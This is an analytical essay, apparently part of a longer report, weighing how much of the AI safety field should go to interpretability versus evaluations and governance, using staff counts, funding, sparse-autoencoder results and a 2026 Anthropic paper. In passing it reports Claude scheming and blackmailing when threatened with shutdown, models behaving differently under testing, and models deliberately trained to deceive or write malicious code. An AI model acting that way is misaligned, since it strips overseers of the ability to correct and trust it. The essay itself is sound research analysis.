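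Lists of funders show roughly where different kinds of money go. Arb lists Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving as a funder of eight of the 12 evaluation agendas and six of the 14 interpretability agendas. The British government, mostly through the UK AI Security Institute, appears for five evaluation agendas but only one interpretability agenda, lie detection. A government has reason to pay for tests, since it can act on the results. These counts are incomplete, since Arb names no funder for reverse engineering, the largest interpretability agenda. They also ignore grant size, so a $50,000 grant counts as much as a $5 million one.

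AI companies pay for much of the work from their own budgets, which a list of grants would not include. Arb estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of the staff at each of five large companies, but it has no figures for what those teams spend. The only company total it gives is £1.3 billion for Google DeepMind in 2024. That figure is not limited to safety work, and it leaves out most of the company's spending, such as the computing for its Gemini models.

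Company researchers probably cost more than researchers elsewhere, because they earn more and use more computing. Interpretability's share of spending would therefore exceed its share of people if a larger proportion of its researchers work at companies. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a safety researcher costs $1 million a year at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, and $200,000 anywhere else. The 604 people in McAleese's count would then cost about $193 million, and the 122 in interpretability about $56 million. Interpretability would have 29 per cent of the money, compared with 20 per cent of the people. If half the staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do interpretability, its share of the money would be about 31 per cent. The gap would be smaller if the real difference in costs is smaller, or if companies spend heavily on computing for evaluations and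 oversight but not for interpretability.

### How quickly the share can change

These counts describe the field in late 2025. McAleese fitted a curve to his data and found that the number of technical FTEs rises by 21 per cent a year, and Arb Research also puts growth at around 20 per cent. At that rate, the 604 people of September 2025 would have become about 730 a year later. Interpretability's share, which was 20 per cent, would have fallen to 17 per cent if none of the newcomers had gone into it and risen to 34 per cent if all of them had.

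Organisations founded in 2024 lean strongly towards interpretability. McAleese's table lists 15 of them, with 83 FTEs in total, and 57 of those FTEs are at the six interpretability organisations, especially Goodfire and Transluce. This doesn't show where most newcomers went, because existing organisations were hiring too, and McAleese doesn't record how their staff changed from year to year.

Growth at this rate makes a moderate correction possible without anyone leaving interpretability. Suppose interpretability has 20 per cent of the technical field and deserves 15. If it stopped growing while the whole field kept growing by 21 per cent a year, it would reach the right share in about a year and a half. If it deserves only 10 per cent, this would take nearly four years. A critic who expects very capable AI systems before then would have a reason to ask people to switch. An increase could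 be much faster. If every newcomer joined interpretability, it could reach 30 per cent in less than a year, though in practice other areas would keep recruiting too.

The estimates compare as follows. Ranges in brackets show how far the share could move if the labels or estimates behind it are wrong.

| Measure | Date | Interpretability's share | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff by organisation (McAleese) | September 2025 | 20% (14–28%) | Gives each company a single label |
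| The same, without Anthropic | September 2025 | 15% | Leaves out a large interpretability team |
| Technical and non-technical staff (McAleese) | September 2025 | 11% | Includes advocates, forecasters and a regulator |
| Technical staff by topic (Arb Research) | November 2025 | 23–28% (14–43%) | Counts some people several times |
| The same, without "iterative alignment" | November 2025 | About 33% | Leaves out the companies' largest group of alignment staff |
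| Papers and posts (Arb Research) | December 2024 to November 2025 | 26% | Covers a hand-picked list with some repeats |

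## Whether interpretability is neglected or crowded

People who think interpretability has too many researchers usually argue as follows:

- Interpretability has more people than its rivals, relative to the good that each field can do.
- Each person who joins a field does less good than the one before.
- The next person would therefore do more good in another field.

The conclusion follows only if the next person would be about equally good at either kind of work. It also depends on each field's weight, meaning how much good it would do to double the field. With logarithmic returns, the good one more person does is proportional to that weight divided by the number of people already in the field. McAleese's 2025 count gives interpretability 122 people and evaluations 100, so the next person would do more good in evaluations unless interpretability has at least 1.22 times the weight. Someone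 who thinks doubling interpretability would do a quarter more good than doubling evaluations should send the next person to interpretability, even though it is the larger field.

Returns diminish partly because researchers duplicate one another's work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team warns in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that once a finding becomes famous, many people will have the same idea for a follow-up. The team expects discoveries to be easier in settings that few people have explored, and new models keep creating such settings. For example, researchers had predicted for years that models might behave differently when tested, but apart from minor cases they did not see this happen before 2025. If the supply of good questions grows as fast as the field, the field can grow without becoming crowded, because each new researcher can do as much good as the last.

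### Segerie's claim and Ngo's concession

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches AI safety, made the best-known version of the crowding argument in a long critique of interpretability published in 2023. He thought too many junior researchers were doing interpretability rather than other technical work. At ARENA, a programme that trains people for technical AI safety, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were about interpretability. Apart Research's weekend research competitions drew about three times as many participants when the subject was interpretability. At SERI MATS, a mentoring programme, the interpretability groups were among the hardest to get into, and Segerie worried that rejected applicants were losing motivation.

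These figures describe what people worked on during training, and they may have done something else afterwards. An organiser of ARENA objected that the final projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, not to turn participants into safety researchers. Competition for places is even weaker evidence, because if 200 people apply for ten places, the field gains only ten people. By 2025, roughly a fifth to a quarter of technical safety researchers worked on interpretability, far below its share of ARENA's projects. Segerie himself was less confident that senior researchers were over-represented. By the time he wrote, Redwood Research and Conjecture had partly moved away from interpretability, while Apollo Research, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had new teams working on it.

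Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, rejected most of the critique. He called interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of how deep learning works, and thought this was enough to recommend it. He also objected to judging new science by whether anyone can foresee its uses, a dispute that depends on how well past results predict future ones. But he agreed that, going by Segerie's numbers, people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

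Ngo conceded only that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability, and he relied on Segerie's figures for that. Still, his agreement counts for more than another critic's would, because he ranks the field so highly. His position is consistent, since even the most valuable field can have too many people.

Ngo thought researchers chose interpretability mainly because no alternative looked as promising to them. He suggested that the best way to correct the balance would be to argue in detail for the alternatives. Segerie had listed several, including attacks that expose a model's weaknesses, benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and technical work to make regulation enforceable, but he had said he would not argue for them at length.

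Segerie considered governance the neglected field. He wrote that most AI safety funding went to alignment and doubted that this was the best allocation. He said he would be happy to invest in alignment again once society could reliably avoid catastrophes from misuse and gross negligence. He thought enough coordination between companies and governments could prevent disaster, but no amount of progress in interpretability would be enough without it. Ngo answered that most research on coordination is shallow, because it helps people act now but does little to help them act better in the long term.

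McAleese's figures support Segerie's comparison between governance and alignment as a whole, since technical researchers outnumbered people at governance organisations by nearly three to one in 2025. But governance had nearly twice as many people as interpretability alone. With logarithmic returns, the next person would do more good in governance only if governance had more than 1.8 times the weight of interpretability. This threshold may have been lower in 2023, since 50 of the governance staff work at the European AI Office, which opened in 2024. Without them, the threshold would be 1.4.

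Segerie would probably accept either threshold, because he considers coordination far more valuable than interpretability. Someone who thinks the two fields matter equally should see governance as more crowded. The case for moving people from interpretability to governance therefore depends on how important governance is rather than how few people work on it.

### More than what?

In April 2025, Amodei made the opposite case. He wrote that interpretability receives less attention than the constant stream of new models but is arguably more important. He urged other companies and universities to put more into the field and said Anthropic was increasing its own commitment. He also thought neuroscientists should consider switching to interpretability, because data are much easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains.

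Amodei compares interpretability with building and releasing more capable models, while Segerie compares it with other ways of making AI safe, so both could be right. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and 50 work on safety, including 15 on interpretability. If it moved another 50 people from building models to safety and assigned five of them to interpretability, its interpretability team would grow from 15 people to 20, but the team's share of the company's safety researchers would fall from 30 per cent to 20. This change would provide both the increase Amodei asked for and the more varied portfolio Segerie wanted.

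They disagree about what to do when the extra interpretability researchers would otherwise have worked on another part of safety. This may be common. If a company's managers fix the safety budget first, the interpretability team can grow only by taking money from other safety teams. A foundation that funds only AI safety has the same problem. Amodei doesn't help either of them much, because he doesn't compare what the same money would do in evaluations or governance. He also recommends laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, and export controls on computer chips, but he says society should do all of these things and doesn't rank them. His argument is more useful to a neuroscientist choosing a new subject or to a company that can move people from product development.

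*A Pragmatic Vision* is also mainly about dividing effort among people who already care about safety, but some other defenders of the field make the wider comparison. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* judges methods by how much they would help with early transformative systems (AI that could profoundly change society but people might still be able to evaluate and control), and by this standard treats interpretability as one approach among several. This supports funding interpretability, but less strongly than Amodei's description of a race that interpretability has to win.

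### Crowded and neglected topics within the field

A field can be crowded in some topics and neglected in others. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind considered whether ambitious reverse engineering was overcrowded and found it "pretty hard to tell". The team's impression was that most interpretability researchers favoured curiosity-driven basic science over pragmatic work. But full reverse engineering is a narrower goal, and people had discussed it more often than they had clearly pursued it. Arb Research estimated that more people worked on reverse engineering than on pragmatic work, which fits the team's impression, but its categories overlap too much to confirm it.

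The Google DeepMind team was much more definite about reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In a companion essay, it called the interpretability of these models "extremely neglected". Most existing methods examine a single forward pass, the run through the network's layers that produces one token. A reasoning model may produce thousands of tokens, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. Much of the computation that matters is therefore spread over many passes, and researchers don't know in advance which ones to study.

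Chance makes this harder because the model usually picks each token at random from a range of likely ones, so small differences early on can lead to a completely different line of reasoning. Researchers who want to know whether a sentence affected the answer cannot simply delete it and compare the results, because the model may go on to write something unrelated. If they edit the sentence instead, the new text may be something the model would never have written, and they may learn little from its response about how it normally behaves.

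Two projects that the team supervised have made some progress. In one, researchers had a model continue its reasoning 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. If the second set reached the right answer more often, the sentence had probably helped. In the other, researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The base model could already go back and correct itself if it was made to write "Wait", but it was bad at judging when to do so. The researchers let the base model do most of the writing and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

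These results suggest that research on reasoning models is tractable as well as neglected. The evidence is not impartial, because it comes from a team that supervised the work and wanted others to join it. It also dates from 2025, and the team's public appeal may since have attracted enough researchers to fill the gap. But the team had less to gain from its judgement of sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 studying. It gave them a lower priority because they did not seem useful enough to justify how much work the field was putting into them, and it thought a researcher could have a large impact much more easily with reasoning models.

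An important, neglected topic may not be a good choice if researchers can't make much progress on it yet. One example is translating the reasoning of experimental models that think in lists of numbers instead of words, which would make their chains of thought unreadable. Google DeepMind's team expects developers to eventually adopt such models and considers finding a way to translate their reasoning a high priority. However, it doesn't know which of today's designs resemble the ones developers will use, so it thinks researchers can do only a limited amount of useful work now.

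These differences weaken the crowding argument as advice to an individual. Suppose the next person would do one unit of good working on sparse autoencoders, two on evaluations and three on interpreting reasoning models. If most newcomers to interpretability choose sparse autoencoders, the average newcomer would do more good in evaluations. But someone who is free to choose would do the most good by staying in interpretability and studying reasoning models. A funder can select projects in the same way, but a university department that hires an interpretability researcher without knowing what she will work on should expect something closer to the average. Every field has neglected topics, though, so evaluations may also contain one worth three units or more. A fair comparison would be between the best available projects in each field, and nobody has collected the data for that.

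### What companies would pay for anyway

Interpretability also has commercial uses. Amodei says Anthropic will try to turn it into a competitive advantage, especially in industries that highly value explanations of decisions. Mortgage lenders, for example, are legally required to explain their decisions, so they can't use models that nobody can interpret. He advises competitors who don't want Anthropic to gain this advantage to invest more in interpretability themselves. Anthropic also invests in interpretability startups.

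One of these is Goodfire, which uses interpretability to understand and design AI models. It has raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying it in 2026 for more than $5 billion. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. OpenAI leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that the talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher at Goodfire.

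A philanthropist adds less by paying for research that companies and investors would fund anyway. Suppose a foundation is considering a $1 million interpretability project, and there is a 60 per cent chance a company would otherwise fund it. On average, the grant adds only 40 per cent of the project's value. An evaluation project that does half as much good would be a better use of the money if nobody else would fund it. This assumes the company would put the money it saves into its products. If it would put some into other safety research, the grant adds more.

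The usual reply is that commercial money may not fund the research that matters for safety. A customer who wants an explanation for a rejected mortgage may not need to know whether a model would deceive its developers. But the two kinds of research overlap. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* begins with an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, which OpenAI's testing had failed to catch, and then describes the discovery that Anthropic's Claude would scheme and blackmail when threatened with shutdown. A company has commercial reasons to fix an unreliable product, and some of the same methods may help with more dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's interest in Goodfire after the breaches also suggests that companies will pay to find out why a model did something harmful. Google DeepMind's team makes this one of the main tasks of pragmatic interpretability.

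If even a tenth of Goodfire's $150 million went to research useful for safety, that would be $15 million, more than a third of what Open Philanthropy offered in its 2025 call for proposals for all technical safety research. Goodfire will probably spend its money over several years, and the true share could be well below a tenth, but a foundation would be unwise to assume it is zero.

Companies have less reason to pay for interpretability research that would help outsiders check their claims, or that might produce evidence forcing them to delay a profitable model. They may also keep useful results to themselves. If a large developer bought a leading interpretability company, the developer's rivals and independent auditors could lose access to that company's tools. A philanthropist can add more by paying for public tools, independent audits and research on models that anyone can download. Commercial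 funding is a good reason to be selective about interpretability grants, but only a weak reason to stop making them.

If interpretability is crowded, that strengthens the case for funding governance more than the case for funding evaluations. AI companies and governments already pay for many evaluations, so a grant there might also replace money that someone else would have spent. Companies are unlikely to fund independent research into laws that would constrain them.

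### Whether interpretability speeds up AI

Understanding how a model works can help people build a better one. If interpretability research makes AI more capable before anyone knows how to make it safe, the harm from that should be subtracted from the research's benefits. Suppose interpretability has a weight of 2 out of 10, as in the earlier illustration. If faster AI progress cancels a quarter of its value, its weight falls to 1.5, the total falls to 9.5, and its share falls from 20 to 16 per cent. If the harm exceeds the benefit, its share should be zero.

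*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* compares interpretability to the American space programme, which at its peak took 4.4 per cent of the federal budget. Landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon required much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The paper suggests that commercial incentives similarly attract idealistic researchers to safety work that helps companies build better products. Its example is Hyena, a network design that processes long texts with less computation than the standard method. Hyena's developers tested it on benchmarks from mechanistic interpretability.

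Elliot Mckernon and Justin Shovelain give a similar example in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023). Anthropic's researchers had discovered induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern it has already seen. A model that has read "Harriet Vane" once can use them to predict "Vane" the next time it reads "Harriet". Two papers on improving AI capabilities cited this discovery as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed that it was.

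Neither example shows how much faster AI progress became. The developers might have reached the same designs another way, and the work that inspired them may have contributed little to the final result. Some other evidence is weaker. Segerie pointed to a technique that makes models run faster by reading their predictions from a middle layer. It resembles an interpretability method called the logit lens, but the paper that introduced the technique did not cite the logit lens. Mckernon and Shovelain also mention Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which outperformed its competitors because its developers had found a better rule for scaling models up. That rule describes how a model's size should grow with computing power, but does not describe the mechanisms inside the model. According to one reply to *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, interpretability has so far been of little use for capabilities,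 which may even have counted against it when companies decided what to fund.

The harm could grow if the field succeeds. Nate Soares, whom Mckernon and Shovelain quote, expects that interpretability would seriously improve capabilities before it advanced far enough to make AI safe. Mckernon and Shovelain are most worried about models that can interpret themselves. GPT-4 has already been used to explain neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, and a future model that could explain its own neurons and write code might improve itself quickly. Anyone who weights ambitious interpretability heavily because a breakthrough would be so valuable should also count the larger harm it might bring.

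The best reply uses the same reasoning as the argument about commercial funding. Companies that want more capable models have a strong incentive to look for useful insights themselves. Mckernon and Shovelain suspect that commercially motivated researchers vastly outnumber those motivated by safety, and conclude that the safety-motivated researchers could leave without much effect on how carefully the field is run. If so, their staying would not speed up AI progress much either. They add research that companies would not have done, such as public methods for detecting deception, and this research has the clearest benefit for safety.

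This reply works less well for basic science, where a safety researcher may discover something that companies weren't looking for and, by publishing it, make it available to every developer. Mckernon and Shovelain suggest sharing the riskiest results only with selected people, but that would also keep those results from many outside researchers who could use them for safety.

Other alignment research may also speed up AI. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* makes the same complaint about research on getting models to follow instructions, without which ChatGPT could not have reached 100 million users so quickly. Scalable oversight could have a similar effect by helping companies train models on tasks that people cannot easily check, and evaluations can show developers where their models need improvement. If the harm cancelled a quarter of the good in every field, interpretability's share would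 stay at 20 per cent. Governance research probably adds the least to models' capabilities, so this objection should move some resources towards governance, but it gives much less reason to prefer oversight or evaluations.

The choice of topic within interpretability may matter more than how crowded the field is. Mckernon and Shovelain consider it safer to study what a model values than how it plans, because developers could use what they learn about its planning to improve it. They also prefer tools that explain models to people over tools that explain models to other models. Google DeepMind's team, by contrast, is particularly keen on AI agents that carry out interpretability research, since it doubts that people alone can keep up as models grow.

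## What past results say about future returns

Most people judge what share of the alignment portfolio interpretability deserves by what the field has achieved so far. Critics say years of work have produced little of practical use, and conclude that funders should expect little from the next few years and spend less on it.

### The argument from a poor record

Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who has criticised the field for years, puts this argument most bluntly. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, list five lines of work that raised hopes and then disappointed:

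- Feature visualisation, introduced in 2015, looks for what activates individual neurons in an image classifier. Some neurons seemed to detect whiskers, but typical visualisations are hard to make sense of.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a model's decision. Researchers later found that some maps barely changed when they set layers of the model to random values, so the maps could not be showing what the model had learned.
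- In BERT, an early language model, one neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern. On a different dataset, it responded to quite different sentences.
- Google DeepMind's researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that carried out one task. Their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

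Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on interpretability research so far "roughly nonexistent". They would let some of the research continue on a smaller scale and plan on the assumption that it will fail. They expect more disappointments because a leading model's weights take up terabytes, and a person can keep only about a paragraph of explanation in mind. An explanation that short has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

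When Google DeepMind's team gave up on complete reverse-engineering later in 2025, Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He thought the community should ask why the approach had dominated for years, and he blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah. Hendrycks had foreseen the outcome himself, since he left interpretability out of a list of open safety problems he helped write in 2021.

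Hendrycks's list of failures leaves out whatever worked, so it isn't a full record. He and Hiscott also recommend an alternative, representation engineering, that counts as interpretability, broadly defined. It finds patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them. They say it has made models more honest and harder to attack. Hendrycks helped develop the method, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but if he is right, interpretability as a whole has a much better record than the mechanistic branch. His argument is a reason to cut funding for mechanistic research, but some of that money could stay within interpretability.

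Years of failure are also weaker evidence than they seem when a goal is hard and all-or-nothing. In the earlier illustration, complete reverse-engineering would require between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. If we add an even chance that it is impossible, the first 1,000 researcher-years have a 17 per cent chance of success. If they fail, the chance that the goal is possible drops from 50 per cent to 40, and the next 1,000 researcher-years have a 6 per cent chance of reaching it.

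The second thousand is therefore a much worse investment than the first. But a funder who understood the odds would have known this from the start and given the second thousand a 5 per cent chance of success. If she thought that chance was worth paying for, the failure of the first thousand gives her no reason to stop.

Failure at a smaller goal says more, if success at it should have come first. Google DeepMind's work on SAEs is the best-documented example.

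### Why Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders

In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could make any activation understandable. The team mainly measured how accurately an SAE could rebuild a model's activations with a given number of active features. New designs improved this score, and the method kept working on large models, but the team later concluded that it had learned little in the first six months about whether its hope was realistic.

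Nobody knew what a better score meant. Perfect reconstruction would have been a great result, but it was very unlikely, and the team could not say what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. Researchers also could not check the features against the truth, since nobody knows which concepts a model uses. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared SAEs trained on real language models with SAEs trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many settings, both kinds of SAE got similar scores for reconstruction and for how well an automatic system could explain their features.

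In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They expected SAEs to have an advantage over ordinary probes, which can use any pattern in the activations, including ones that separate the training examples only by accident. A probe that uses only a few SAE features, representing concepts such as danger or violence, should be less likely to rely on such patterns and should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

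The team trained its probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, for 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and some of the harmless ones contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent requests that were not in the training data.

The ordinary probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

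The team also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These scored lower than probes on the original activations, by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had discarded information that the task needed.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. All the questions were in the harmless set, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The team corrected the data, which presumably helped the ordinary probe too, so the comparison slightly understates the value of SAEs. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could also reveal such flaws. It also reports that SAEs sometimes did better on individual datasets, but that adding them to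 a collection of ordinary probes brought no consistent improvement.

Smith and colleagues did not think their own result by itself justified a change of direction. They could not tell whether the SAEs had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or whether the concept was too complicated for a few features to capture, and they were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE would have beaten the baselines. But other groups had reported failures when using SAEs to steer models and to remove knowledge from them, and the few clear wins over good baselines came mostly from niche or contrived settings. The team reasoned that convincing successes would be easier to find if SAEs were a big step forward.

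The team still considered SAEs useful, especially for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. But the hope that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability was what had justified the field's large investment. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose SAEs have a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good and will otherwise do 5. Their expected value is 24 units. If the chance of the large success drops to 2 per cent, the expected value falls to about 7, even though SAEs are as useful today as before.

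This was a reallocation within interpretability. The team planned to compare models before and after training, study models that researchers had trained to deceive, and interpret reasoning models. The newsletter edition of Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay reports that Google DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability, but the edition on the AI Frontiers website correctly limits the claim to SAEs.

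The SAEs lost to a linear probe, one of interpretability's oldest and simplest tools, and Google DeepMind has since put probes into use in Gemini. The test therefore lowered the value of one expensive kind of interpretability and raised the value of a cheap one. It would have been bad news for the entire field if the SAEs had lost to a method that ignores a model's internals. A funder could spend less on interpretability because probes cost so little, but she could hardly say that the field had produced nothing.

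### Breakthroughs that nobody can foresee

Richard Ngo rejects judging new science by its practical payoff. He replied to Segerie's 2023 critique that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before people understood it, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical value. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction, Ngo raised the same objection to asking how research will pay off within ten years.

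Christopher Potts of Stanford, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), recalls that researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and that people considered number theory irrelevant until modern encryption needed it. He thinks interpretability should be easier than biology, since people designed neural networks and can inspect them completely. He adds that biologists are not discouraged by the difficulty of their task.

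Potts concedes that interpretability has not yet done much for safety. When ChatGPT became excessively flattering, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a responsible circuit. In August 2025, Potts felt he had no safety success to point to, though Anthropic came closer soon afterwards when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests. He had more examples of interpretability improving models' capabilities, including a 2013 method that helped its inventors build a leading image classifier. These are scientific successes, but a funder who worries about faster AI progress may consider them harmful.

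Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (late 2025) that the ambitious programme is already making progress. He compares it to a debugger, which shows a programmer what a program is doing at each step. Without one, a programmer has to add print statements and guess from the output, and may not notice that her assumptions are wrong. Gao also thinks an alignment method is more likely to keep working on future models if people understand why it works now.

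Gao's main evidence is that circuits have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. With 64 channels per head, the circuit used over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day. However, the team achieved this by training new models with very few connections, and Gao accepts that the technique cannot scale to the most capable models. He hopes that fully understanding a model as large as GPT-1, from 2018, would teach researchers how to build an understandable GPT-2.

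One reader objected that complete understanding is unattainable, because being sure of the answer to even one question about a model would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in it that could change the answer. If Gao would settle for less certainty, the reader did not see why the programme should still be called ambitious. The reader still wanted most of this research to stay in the portfolio, because it might produce new tools and might apply to very different AI systems. Gao says that full understanding may be impossible, but defends the programme as a big bet with a big payoff.

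These arguments support spending something on interpretability, but they give little guidance on how much. Potts's examples come from fields that succeeded, and nobody keeps a list of the neglected subjects that stayed useless. Even if a breakthrough would be enormously valuable, a funder needs to estimate how much her money would raise the chance of one. Suppose $10 million spent on evaluations reliably does one unit of good, and the same sum spent on interpretability raises the chance of a breakthrough by a tenth of a percentage point. The breakthrough would have to be worth more than 1,000 units to justify the grant. If the increase is one percentage point, the threshold falls to 100 units. Ngo's examples do not help her judge which increase is more likely.

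If nobody can foresee which basic research will matter, the same is true of interpretability's rivals. Segerie objected that one could defend any research with Ngo's argument. Another researcher told Ngo that anyone who wants a principled understanding of deep learning should work directly on mathematical theories of how networks learn, and use interpretability to find out where the theories fail. Ngo answered that it is hard to use such theories to connect a network to the world it learns about.

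Past results provide some evidence for interpretability. Researchers trained a model only to predict moves in the board game Othello and found that it had learned to represent the board, which most theories of deep learning had given no reason to expect. This is a good reason to prefer interpretability to a theory that cannot explain such results, but it depends on a specific claim about what interpretability can discover, which critics can dispute. If returns are logarithmic, a funder who thought five kinds of basic research equally promising would divide the basic research budget equally among them. Interpretability would need evidence of this kind to get more than a fifth.

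Potts, an enthusiastic defender of interpretability, comes closest to proposing an allocation. If his livelihood depended on judging how risky a model was, he would rely in the near term on huge amounts of adversarial testing by teams of people and AI systems. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects the tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

### Whether practical tests starve understanding

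Members of Google DeepMind's team disagree about how much undirected basic science there should be. The team accepts that it might produce the most important insights, but expects more than enough of it to be done because researchers enjoy it. Hendrycks and Hiscott similarly suspect that mechanistic interpretability attracts people who like neat explanations.

Enjoyment explains why many people want to do the work, but it doesn't show that too many are doing it. Funders and employers might already limit the number of places. The team also admits that people who enjoy their research are often more productive. Its advice to individual researchers is more modest than its critics sometimes suggest. Researchers can follow their curiosity for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and should then try to show that their findings help with a measurable task. If they can't, they should usually move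 on.

A critic argued in 2026 that this approach is a trap because pragmatists compare research on a model's internals, which takes extra work, with methods that avoid that work. The projects that survive are then the ones that beat simple baselines, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works. The critic thinks interpretability needs separate scores for understanding and practical results, and fears that the second will gradually replace the first. The critic's example is a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. It may be useful for monitoring, but its developers admit that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a description, and that the description may include things that are not there.

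The history of SAEs supports only part of this criticism. For months, researchers tried to improve a score that was unrelated to practical use and also turned out to be a poor measure of understanding. Practical tests revealed what they had missed. But requiring new methods to quickly beat simple ones would have stopped many technologies that needed years of development. Google DeepMind's test also could not show whether the flaws in SAEs were permanent.

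Interpretability research can also be tested without measuring practical results. Google DeepMind's team accepts any prediction that could turn out to be false, such as what will happen if someone changes a particular activation. Finding a hidden goal that someone else has trained into a model also counts. Gao favours strict tests, such as removing everything outside a proposed circuit and checking whether the model still performs the task. By his account, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. A funder could therefore keep paying for basic research and still insist on evidence of progress, by judging ambitious projects on whether their predictions come true without expecting them to beat a probe that needs little compute at detecting misuse.

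### What the 2026 results add

The most prominent new result comes from Anthropic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each layer, the paper calculates a matrix J, which gives the average effect, over 1,000 prompts, of a small change in that layer's activation on the model's final activations, at the same token and later ones. Multiplying an activation by J, and then applying the model's own last step for turning activations into words, produces a ranked list of words that the activation inclines the model to say. The paper calls this tool the J-lens, and the representations it finds the J-space.

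These representations matter for reasoning as well as for speech. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing down its steps, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared in the J-space in turn. When researchers replaced "ant" with "spider" there, the model answered a question about the number of legs with 8 instead of 6. When they suppressed the whole J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. The J-lens also showed the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code.

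The finding then led to a new way of training models. If a model reasons with things it might say, changing what it would say could change how it reasons. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the new representations from the J-space. Ngo and Potts describe this kind of sequence, in which a scientific discovery suggests an application that people had not been looking for.

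Anthropic was studying its own models, so outside checks are important. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a commentary by Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that the core claims also held on Qwen 3.6 27B, which anyone can download. Other parts of the work may be less secure. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* relays the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's criticisms that an older and simpler tool, the logit lens, already finds much of the same structure, and that the division of a model's layers into three stages does not clearly appear in open models.

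The result supports exploratory research on model internals more than it supports complete reverse-engineering. The J-lens replaces all the later layers with one averaged matrix, so it shows which concepts a model is using but not how the model computes with them. It works only for concepts that correspond to a single token, and the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer's activations, so the J-lens could miss something dangerous in the rest of the model's processing. It did find signs of bad intentions in two misaligned models, but researchers had trained both to misbehave. The evidence would be stronger if the J-lens uncovered a serious problem that nobody had planted and that ordinary testing had missed.

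The paper makes it hard to argue that interpretability has no returns. Suppose the SAE results had led a funder to halve interpretability's weight from 2 to 1, cutting its share from 20 per cent to 11 in the earlier example. If the 2026 results then led her to restore half of that loss, the share would rise to 16 per cent. She should probably spend most of the increase on exploratory work with practical checks, because neither result shows that a complete account of a large model is close.

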